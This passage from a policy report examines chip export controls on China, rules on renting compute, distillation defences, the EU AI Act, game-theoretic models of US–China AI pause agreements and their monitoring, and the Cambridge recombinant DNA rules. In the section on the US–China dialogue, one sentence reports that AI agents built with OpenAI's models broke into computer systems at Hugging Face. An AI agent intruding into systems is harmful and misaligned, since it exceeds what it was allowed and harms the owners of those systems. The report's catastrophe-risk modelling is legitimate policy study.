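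Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, so the United States regulates them by claiming authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses American tools or software to make an advanced chip, it may need an American licence to sell the chip to a Chinese customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge, extended this authority to more foreign chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, explains that a machine made anywhere in the world could fall under the rule if it contained a single American chip.

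The suppliers' governments can still limit what this achieves. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of equipment, spare parts and upgrades, but when Rhodium Group wrote, both governments had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in third countries had used unilateral American controls to win new Chinese business, much as Alcatel had with satellites. Foreign substitutes are therefore a bigger problem for controls on ordinary chipmaking tools than for controls on the most advanced ones.

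The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, also had technical weaknesses. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips and put too much weight on how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, until the rules changed a year later. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s.

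### What China can buy in late 2026

The United States now allows some chip sales to China that it used to refuse. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but no longer the company's best. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

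By May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments after selling $2.4 billion of licensed products to Chinese customers in one quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing restricts imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. It is unclear who had paid for them. If they accounted for the whole $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the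 normal price.

Chinese companies also get chips illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. More recently, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are well above the H200 limit, had been found in a data centre that China Telecom used.

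Until November 2026, Chinese developers had little need to smuggle advanced AI chips because they could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and companies there rented out the computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this appeared to be legal because a 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not make clear whether renting counted. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted some rentals, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect.

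### The limit on renting

The new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, computing power above a set limit to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The National Law Review calculates that the limit equals about 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

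This limit is low even for training an old model. DeepSeek says the final training of V3, the model behind R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or nearly two months on its 2,048 H800s. With 758 chips, it would have taken about five months. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5 has more than four times as many parameters as V3, so training it on 758 chips would be impractical. Smaller rentals are still useful for experiments and serving customers.

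The seller has to check both the data centre and its customers. If the operator can't or won't say who ultimately owns its customers, the seller must treat itself as knowing about a violation until it has resolved the doubt. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain one.

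The rule applies to exports, so it doesn't cover chips in American data centres, which a Chinese company may still be able to rent. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to describe providing computing power as a service outside its export rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The House has passed the bill, but it is not yet law. If a data centre operator challenged the rule in court, BIS would have to explain why it no longer needed the Act.

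The rule seems to have had effects within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, says Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It was also trying to rent more computing power in Europe, although the limit applies there too. A person familiar with the company said computing power available in China could not replace all of its overseas supply, and estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027.

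These delays are good evidence that Chinese developers depended on rented chips, but not yet good evidence that the rule has slowed those developers. The sources are anonymous, and the longest delays are forecasts. Zhipu was already behind schedule with GLM-5.5 when the rule took effect, partly because it had become harder to distil American models. Companies that have fallen behind may also have an incentive to blame the US government.

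Tighter rules on renting chips might push some developers back towards smuggling, which is slower, riskier and more expensive. The controls would still partly succeed, because a developer that pays twice as much for its chips can afford only half as many, and it can't openly build a huge cluster from smuggled ones.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months arguing that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the revenue pays for better chips. Chinese developers also rewrite their software for domestic hardware, which makes it easier for them to buy more of that hardware later. If the argument is right, export controls slow China now but leave the United States with less influence later.

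Chinese companies have made progress. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, although the controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres. SMIC made the processor on older lithography machines by repeating some steps several times. This is slower and produces more faulty chips, but Rhodium Group cites a report that SMIC raised the share of working chips on its AI production line from 20% to 40% in about a year. DeepSeek is now moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's.

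Foreign availability also requires comparable quality and sufficient quantity, and Chinese chips still fall short on both. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin and, at the lowest precision, can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for the Rubin. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has a reason to choose favourable figures. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was defending the H200 sales, also thought China was probably "many years behind", according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*.

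Huawei can make more chips even as its share falls. If it doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own, Huawei's share would halve. The share is the right number for judging whether China can overtake the United States, but China's absolute output matters more for a danger that starts at a fixed level of capability. Controls may therefore preserve the American lead for longer than they can keep a particular dangerous capability out of China's reach.

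The events of 2026 also weaken Huang's argument. When Washington offered China the H200, Beijing limited imports, and Bessent attributed Nvidia's halt to a lack of Chinese orders. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022. It now pursues self-sufficiency whether or not American companies are allowed to sell there, so relaxing the controls would probably restore only part of its old dependence. Huang could reply that the controls convinced Beijing that American supplies were unreliable. Even if he is right, the United States can't reverse that conviction by selling chips now.

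### Guarding the leading models

Followers can train on a stronger model's outputs, so it matters who may use a leading company's models and how much those models reveal. The US government mostly leaves these decisions to the companies. Holland & Knight notes that November's chip rule removed a Biden-era licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The government had already said it would not enforce that requirement. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against model theft in April, but it had not become law by late November.

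One defence is to hide a model's reasoning. The steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers are unusually good training material because they show how to solve a problem as well as the solution. OpenAI has hidden them since it released o1 in 2024, and gives users a summary instead. This makes it harder for honest customers to see where an answer went wrong. The protection is also incomplete, because a company has to show customers the answers they are paying for. A follower can still learn from finished code or use the model to judge its own model's work.

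Companies also check who is using their models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four kinds of evidence that companies can combine: the requests, the customer's identity, the origin of the connection and the pattern of use over time. For example, if thousands of accounts send similar requests and all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, they are unlikely to belong to unrelated customers. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic excluded companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

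Anthropic's claim that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% is hard to verify, because outsiders can't see the exchanges and Anthropic can't count the ones it fails to recognise. The difference between 90% and 99% also matters. By Lambert's figures for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, a 90% cut would still have left Moonshot and MiniMax with 15 to 40 billion tokens, about as much as his own team used. A 99% cut would have left them with 1.5 to 4 billion, which is much less useful. OpenAI has also reported efforts to disrupt distillation, but The Business Times gives no figure for their success.

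The best support for these claims comes from people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot, who told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed both companies. But one of them also said that Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, a follower needs only one of them to have weak defences. Anthropic could therefore bear the full burden of its safeguards while a competitor's laxer policy undid much of their benefit.

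CNAS gives further reasons to expect only partial success. Customers can often use the same model through its developer or through a cloud company such as Amazon, and each company sees only the requests it handles. Cloud companies promise not to share customers' requests with the developers, and privacy law makes it hard for developers to warn one another in time. Once one Chinese developer has copied a skill and released an open-weight model, others can copy the skill from that model without contacting an American company. Data that followers collected in earlier years also stays useful for a while.

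A company can avoid these problems by not selling its best model. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, mainly so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. A restricted model is much harder to distil, but its developer earns far less from it. Rivals may also release a similar model within months, after which the restriction protects very little. Delaying releases would therefore slow followers most if all the leading companies did it together.

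### When foreign companies follow European rules

Foreign companies that follow European rules to keep their European customers sometimes apply those rules everywhere. For example, when European law required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the port on iPhones worldwide. Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and argued that it depends on five conditions.

| Bradford's condition | Why it matters | Frontier AI in Europe |
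|---|---|---|
| Large market | Leaving must cost more than complying | Largely met for American companies, less so for Chinese ones with a big home market |
| Capacity to regulate | Companies must expect enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but a new and untested regulator |
| Strict rules | Companies follow the strictest rule if it also satisfies the others | Met for testing and incident reports |
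| Inelastic target | Whatever the rule covers must be unable to move away | Met, because European customers stay in Europe |
| Indivisibility | A single worldwide version must be cheaper than several | Partly met |

The most doubtful condition for AI is indivisibility, which means that a separate version for one region would be too expensive to make. Apple allows rival app stores on iPhones in Europe, as the law requires, but not in most other countries, because it can change that part of its software cheaply for one region. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung apply the same reasoning to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A separate European version is expensive if a rule affects an early stage of development, but companies can easily make one if the rule affects only something added late, such as a filter or a warning label.

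By this reasoning, the AI Act's rules for the most capable models should work quite well outside Europe too. No company wants to pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe, and if it tests its model for dangerous abilities, the results also apply to the version it sells in Brazil. But a company can also sell the same model everywhere else first and release it in Europe later or not at all, an option that Siegmann and Anderljung's comparison partly obscures.

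### The AI Act outside Europe

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

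Companies that sign the code promise to comply, but signing doesn't prove that they do, and those that refuse are still bound by the law. Most of the American signatories had also published their own safety policies before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much Europe changed their behavior. The code may matter mainly because it makes those policies harder to abandon. A harder test will come when a company would lose months of sales by complying. There has been little time for such a test, because the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

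Some developers exclude Europe in their model licences. Meta's licences for several Llama models that handle both images and text don't cover people and companies based in the EU. Tencent has released Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. These exclusions probably have more to do with data protection and general legal uncertainty than with the AI Act's safety rules. They do little to stop anyone in Europe from downloading the files.

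European rules are harder to enforce on open-weight models than on models that companies sell access to. A company that sells access in Europe has customers, contracts and usually an office there, so a regulator can fine it or have its service blocked. A developer that publishes a model's weights online may have none of these in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law didn't apply to it. The order affected DeepSeek's app, but the weights of R1 stayed available, and European companies could run them on their own computers without sending anything to China.

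The Act is also more lenient towards open models. Their developers don't have to give the authorities technical documentation or appoint a European representative unless the model is capable enough to carry systemic risk, and even then the rules are still hard to enforce against a developer abroad. A regulator can more easily act against a European company that hosts the model or builds a product on it. This protects the company's customers, but the developer has already built the model by then.

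European rules could still influence a Chinese developer that wants to sell in Europe, and perhaps make its models safer. This would help a lot if the same safety work also protected the developer's own laboratory. In Gan's simulations, a pause by the leader lowered the risk much further when the follower became safer too. But a rule that depends on sales has little effect on a model that a company uses only for its own research, where the greatest danger may arise.

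### Which measures slow a follower

Chip controls and restrictions on access to leading models can slow a follower's research. European market rules mostly govern what it sells and might cost it some revenue, but no Chinese developer needs European customers as much as it needs chips.

A government that wants the leader to pause would get the most from defences against distillation at the start of the pause, when the follower still has the most to copy. Once the follower has nearly caught up, keeping outputs away from it achieves little, but a shortage of chips still slows every experiment. The controls on chips would therefore have to hold until the end of the pause, but a long pause would give China more time to build its own chips.

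## When governments can restrain developers together

In Gan's main simulation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months, the longest it can wait, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for those 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, because nobody is catching up in the meantime. The risk falls to 7% with a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3% with one of 36 months.

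If the follower's programme stays dangerous after the leader completes its takeoff, the risk is still 79% after a joint 24-month pause, compared with 94% after a 12-month pause by the leader.

An agreement can work only if enough of the capable countries join and each member has a good chance of discovering that another is cheating in time to respond. American officials made a similar point in 1989, while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. A government paper that Gan cites distinguishes collecting information from judging whether a violation matters and taking countermeasures in time.

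### How the Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer. Its negotiators had to worry that if members closed their factories, companies could make the same chemicals in a country that had not joined and sell them to members.

The members therefore agreed to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A factory outside the treaty would lose its foreign customers, and a country that relied on imported chemicals would lose its supply. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it met the limits anyway.

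The treaty gave poorer members ten extra years to comply. From 1991, richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' additional cost of switching to other chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations is now a party to the treaty.

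The economist Scott Barrett, whose book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country. He attributes much of the Protocol's success to its trade measures. A refusal to trade does an outsider little harm when the treaty has only a few small members, but a lot once most of the large markets have joined.

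The Montreal Protocol had advantages that a pause in AI would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that stopped training new models would have no comparable substitute to sell. The American government also estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it cut CFCs alone.

The members could also tolerate a delay of several years in stopping a violation, because the ozone layer changes slowly. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell. A secret AI programme, by contrast, might overtake a paused rival in less than a year.

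### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan uses a simple game to work out when two rivals would keep an agreement to pause. Each country either pauses or advances.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff for this country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Only this country advances, and its rival never responds | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| Only the rival advances, and this country keeps waiting | 20% | 0.6 |

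To calculate the payoffs, Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A country that cheats successfully gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2. Gan admits that the values of survival and control aren't based on evidence. The other inputs are illustrative too, so the game can show how an agreement might fail but can't be used to predict when a real one would.

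Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. But if inspectors discover a secret programme before it catches up, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a cheater gets 2.5 on average, the same as a country that complies, so inspectors who catch about one violation in three are enough to make cheating unattractive. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers cheating and keeps waiting gets only 0.6.

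If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of m a month, the chance that they find one within w months is

1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

With 12 months to respond, a 32% chance of discovery requires a monthly discovery rate, m, of 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Gan sets the cost of monitoring for each country at 27 times m, or 0.86. This is less than the 1.5 each country gains by cooperating instead of racing, so both would be willing to pay it.

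A cautious government might not be satisfied with this, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### Why the agreement has a deadline

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. They have agreed not to use it to build more capable models, but a country that starts to cheat in the second year has much more computing power than one that starts in the first month, so it can close the same gap in less time.

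| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, the cost passes 1.5, the most that either country would pay. Both would then rather race than keep paying for inspections. Governments could not see this coming from test scores, because the gap in capability would not have changed. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would find it in time if it began on the first day of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

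The deadline moves a lot when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | How long both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |

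Matching safety research makes cooperation safer. In the simulations, it lowers the risk under a joint 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to spend more on preventing it. The deadline would be later than before as long as checking the safety research added less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

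If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement still holds at 31.8 months. By then, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted at the end of the planned 36-month pause, so the game no longer applies.

Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country can do better by changing course alone. Both will cheat if each expects the other to. Inspections can make cooperation possible, but each government still has to expect the other to comply.

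The game also treats overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader's research is much faster once it restarts, and the leader still completes its takeoff first, after 39.6 months. A follower that cares only about finishing first would gain little by cheating, but a follower that could use a temporary lead, perhaps to attack its rival's computer networks, would have more reason to try.

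An agreement is harder to keep when the two countries are more evenly matched. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's original price for monitoring, the countries would never start such an agreement, although they might at half that price. This gives the United States a reason to negotiate while it has far more chips than China, but for the same reason China may prefer to wait.

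### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is recommending this course rather than predicting it. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also calls for AI laboratories to be more open and for power to be spread among more companies and countries.

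Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping earlier. Its coalition, also led by the United States and China, would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave current, safe applications available.

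Under Plan A, each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert programme would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. With Gan's payoffs, a covert programme with a 10% chance of success would be worth about 1.2, compared with 2.5 for complying.

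A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might join an agreement and cheat, because it could want to slow the United States for its own sake. This strategy would work only if China's covert programme slowed less than the American one, since China's declared laboratories would have to slow down too. The objection is therefore most convincing for work that needs few chips and is easy to hide, such as research on better algorithms.

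Another reader worried that developers could steer an audit by controlling what they report. In Gan's game, every discovery is assumed to be true and public, so this problem does not arise. Real inspectors might miss a programme or raise a false alarm, which could restart the race needlessly.

Openness can also be dangerous. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that reassure one side can endanger the other. An inspector who learns how a data centre works may also learn how to attack it or steal from it. If the leader has to reveal its research, the follower can learn from it and catch up faster, which would leave less time to respond. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this danger.

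Plan A's five-year pause is also much longer than any of the agreements in Gan's main example. It could last longer than the example suggests if monitoring became cheap, both countries shared their safety work, or, presumably, they also limited the number of new chips. Otherwise, the countries would have to shorten the pause or tighten inspections as it went on.

Semafor reports that some critics of the plan, who want faster AI development, dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. If the danger is small, governments have less reason to agree to a pause. When Gan lowers the assumed risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75% to 25%, the agreement fails almost immediately at the original monitoring cost and after 5.3 months at half that cost.

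A very high risk can also undermine an agreement. At the 80% risk in Gan's simulated race, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive. The agreement then lasts until month 10.4. A government might therefore need another response to cheating, such as economic sanctions, at the start of a pause.

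### An international agency and a chip treaty

Other proposals are modelled on institutions for controlling nuclear technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests an International AI Agency based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would harmonise countries' rules for frontier AI, check that countries followed them, and help to share the benefits. A treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the new agency had approved their rules.

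This resembles the method of the Montreal Protocol, because members would restrict trade with outsiders and reward countries for joining. Belfield argues that the supply of AI chips is even easier to control than that of nuclear materials. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

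Under the treaty, each advanced chip would have an identity number and be listed in a register. Auditors could check a random sample for missing chips. They might also send coded challenges to chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditors could discover this without seeing the data or the model.

Access to chips may be a weaker incentive for China than access to CFCs was for most countries. China already does without the best American chips, at least officially, and is building its own. An offer of better chips would be more attractive, but those chips would also help China cheat on an agreement. If they brought China closer to American computing power, the United States would have less time to respond to cheating. The offer would be safer if inspectors could track the chips after the sale.

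Belfield's proposals assume that better AI will continue to need more computing power. He says they would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread a training run across many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. Domestic rules could start sooner, and he suggests that governments begin by requiring companies to report large data centres and training runs.

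Developers outside an agreement would be a small problem at first, because the United States and China have authority over nearly all the leading developers, but the problem would grow during a long pause. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall to 1/32 of its original level over Plan A's five-year pause. A company in a third country that could never have kept up with the leading developers as they advanced might well catch up with them by the end of the pause.

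Limits on the size of training runs would have to become stricter over time, as improvements make smaller runs sufficient, and other countries would have to apply them. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to restrict dangerous research as well, which could slow those improvements, but research is harder to inspect than a data centre. Gan's game has only two countries, so it can't show how long they would keep pausing while a third caught up.

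### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on AI when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The next exchange was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

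The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents it would cover or what information they would exchange, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and perhaps employ technical staff to run the channel. One possible trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models did at the American company Hugging Face in July.

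Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would do little to reveal a secret training programme, because a country that was cheating would be unlikely to report itself. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

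Before Trump met Xi again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the meeting to advance the dialogue. He wanted them to share good practices for testing advanced models and to set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The leaders talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American limit on renting chips took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

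Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

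Neither understanding limits how capable an AI model may become. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes an agreement like Plan A unlikely while he is president. He could still accept a narrower agreement with China, since he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

Trade talks have moved faster than the AI dialogue. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed on in May held its first meeting on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing ten days later, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The two governments may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised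 for November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

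## What the public can influence

Voters can influence a technology only through someone who has power over its developers. All three frontier AI companies are American, so Americans mainly have to get their own government to do what they want. Most other people live in countries without a leading developer, where even a government that did what its voters wanted would have far less to regulate.

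The same difference appeared in two older biotechnology disputes. In the 1970s, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had leading genetics laboratories in their own city. Two decades later, Europeans rejected genetically modified crops that farmers on other continents were already planting.

### The Cambridge board

Scientists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 on how to continue recombinant DNA research, but they didn't consult people who lived near the laboratories. The next year, Harvard planned a laboratory for this research at containment level P3, the second strictest of four. It advertised the required public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), and few people came. But some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and an article about the dispute reached the mayor, Alfred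 Vellucci, who had been picking fights with the university for years.

After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two strictest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a review board. City manager James Sullivan, writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), explained how he had chosen the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because each side would have spent its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists had started the dispute and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

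Sullivan appointed local residents instead, including a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. None had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for documents. The board said it never considered whether a ban would cost the universities money or drive researchers away.

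The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the federal ones. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci fought for a ban, lost, and then voted for the board's rules. The council passed the rules 9–0 in February 1977.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, even those that took no federal money. Institutions also had to train their staff, put a community representative on their safety committees, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and try to check whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. The city banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

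The public had less influence in New York and at the federal level. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after biologists lobbied him. A federal bill to set up a national commission died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

### Did the rules drive firms away?

The rules hindered some research at first. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that they forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its new laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or as far away as Long Island. Scheffler adds that fear of delays in Cambridge was one reason the Harvard insulin team took its experiment to Porton Down.

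Companies could move more easily than universities. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it expected demands for regulation elsewhere. Its competitor Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of neighbouring Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

Biogen, a company founded by scientists from several countries, seemed likely to avoid Cambridge for the same reason. When it was looking for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about the city's rules. But its American advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and its managers noted that the argument in Cambridge was already over, while nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do. Biogen even helped revive the rules, after its letter of inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed them in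 1978.

A new version passed in 1981. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then have closed a plant that had cost millions. The council settled for an annual inspection.

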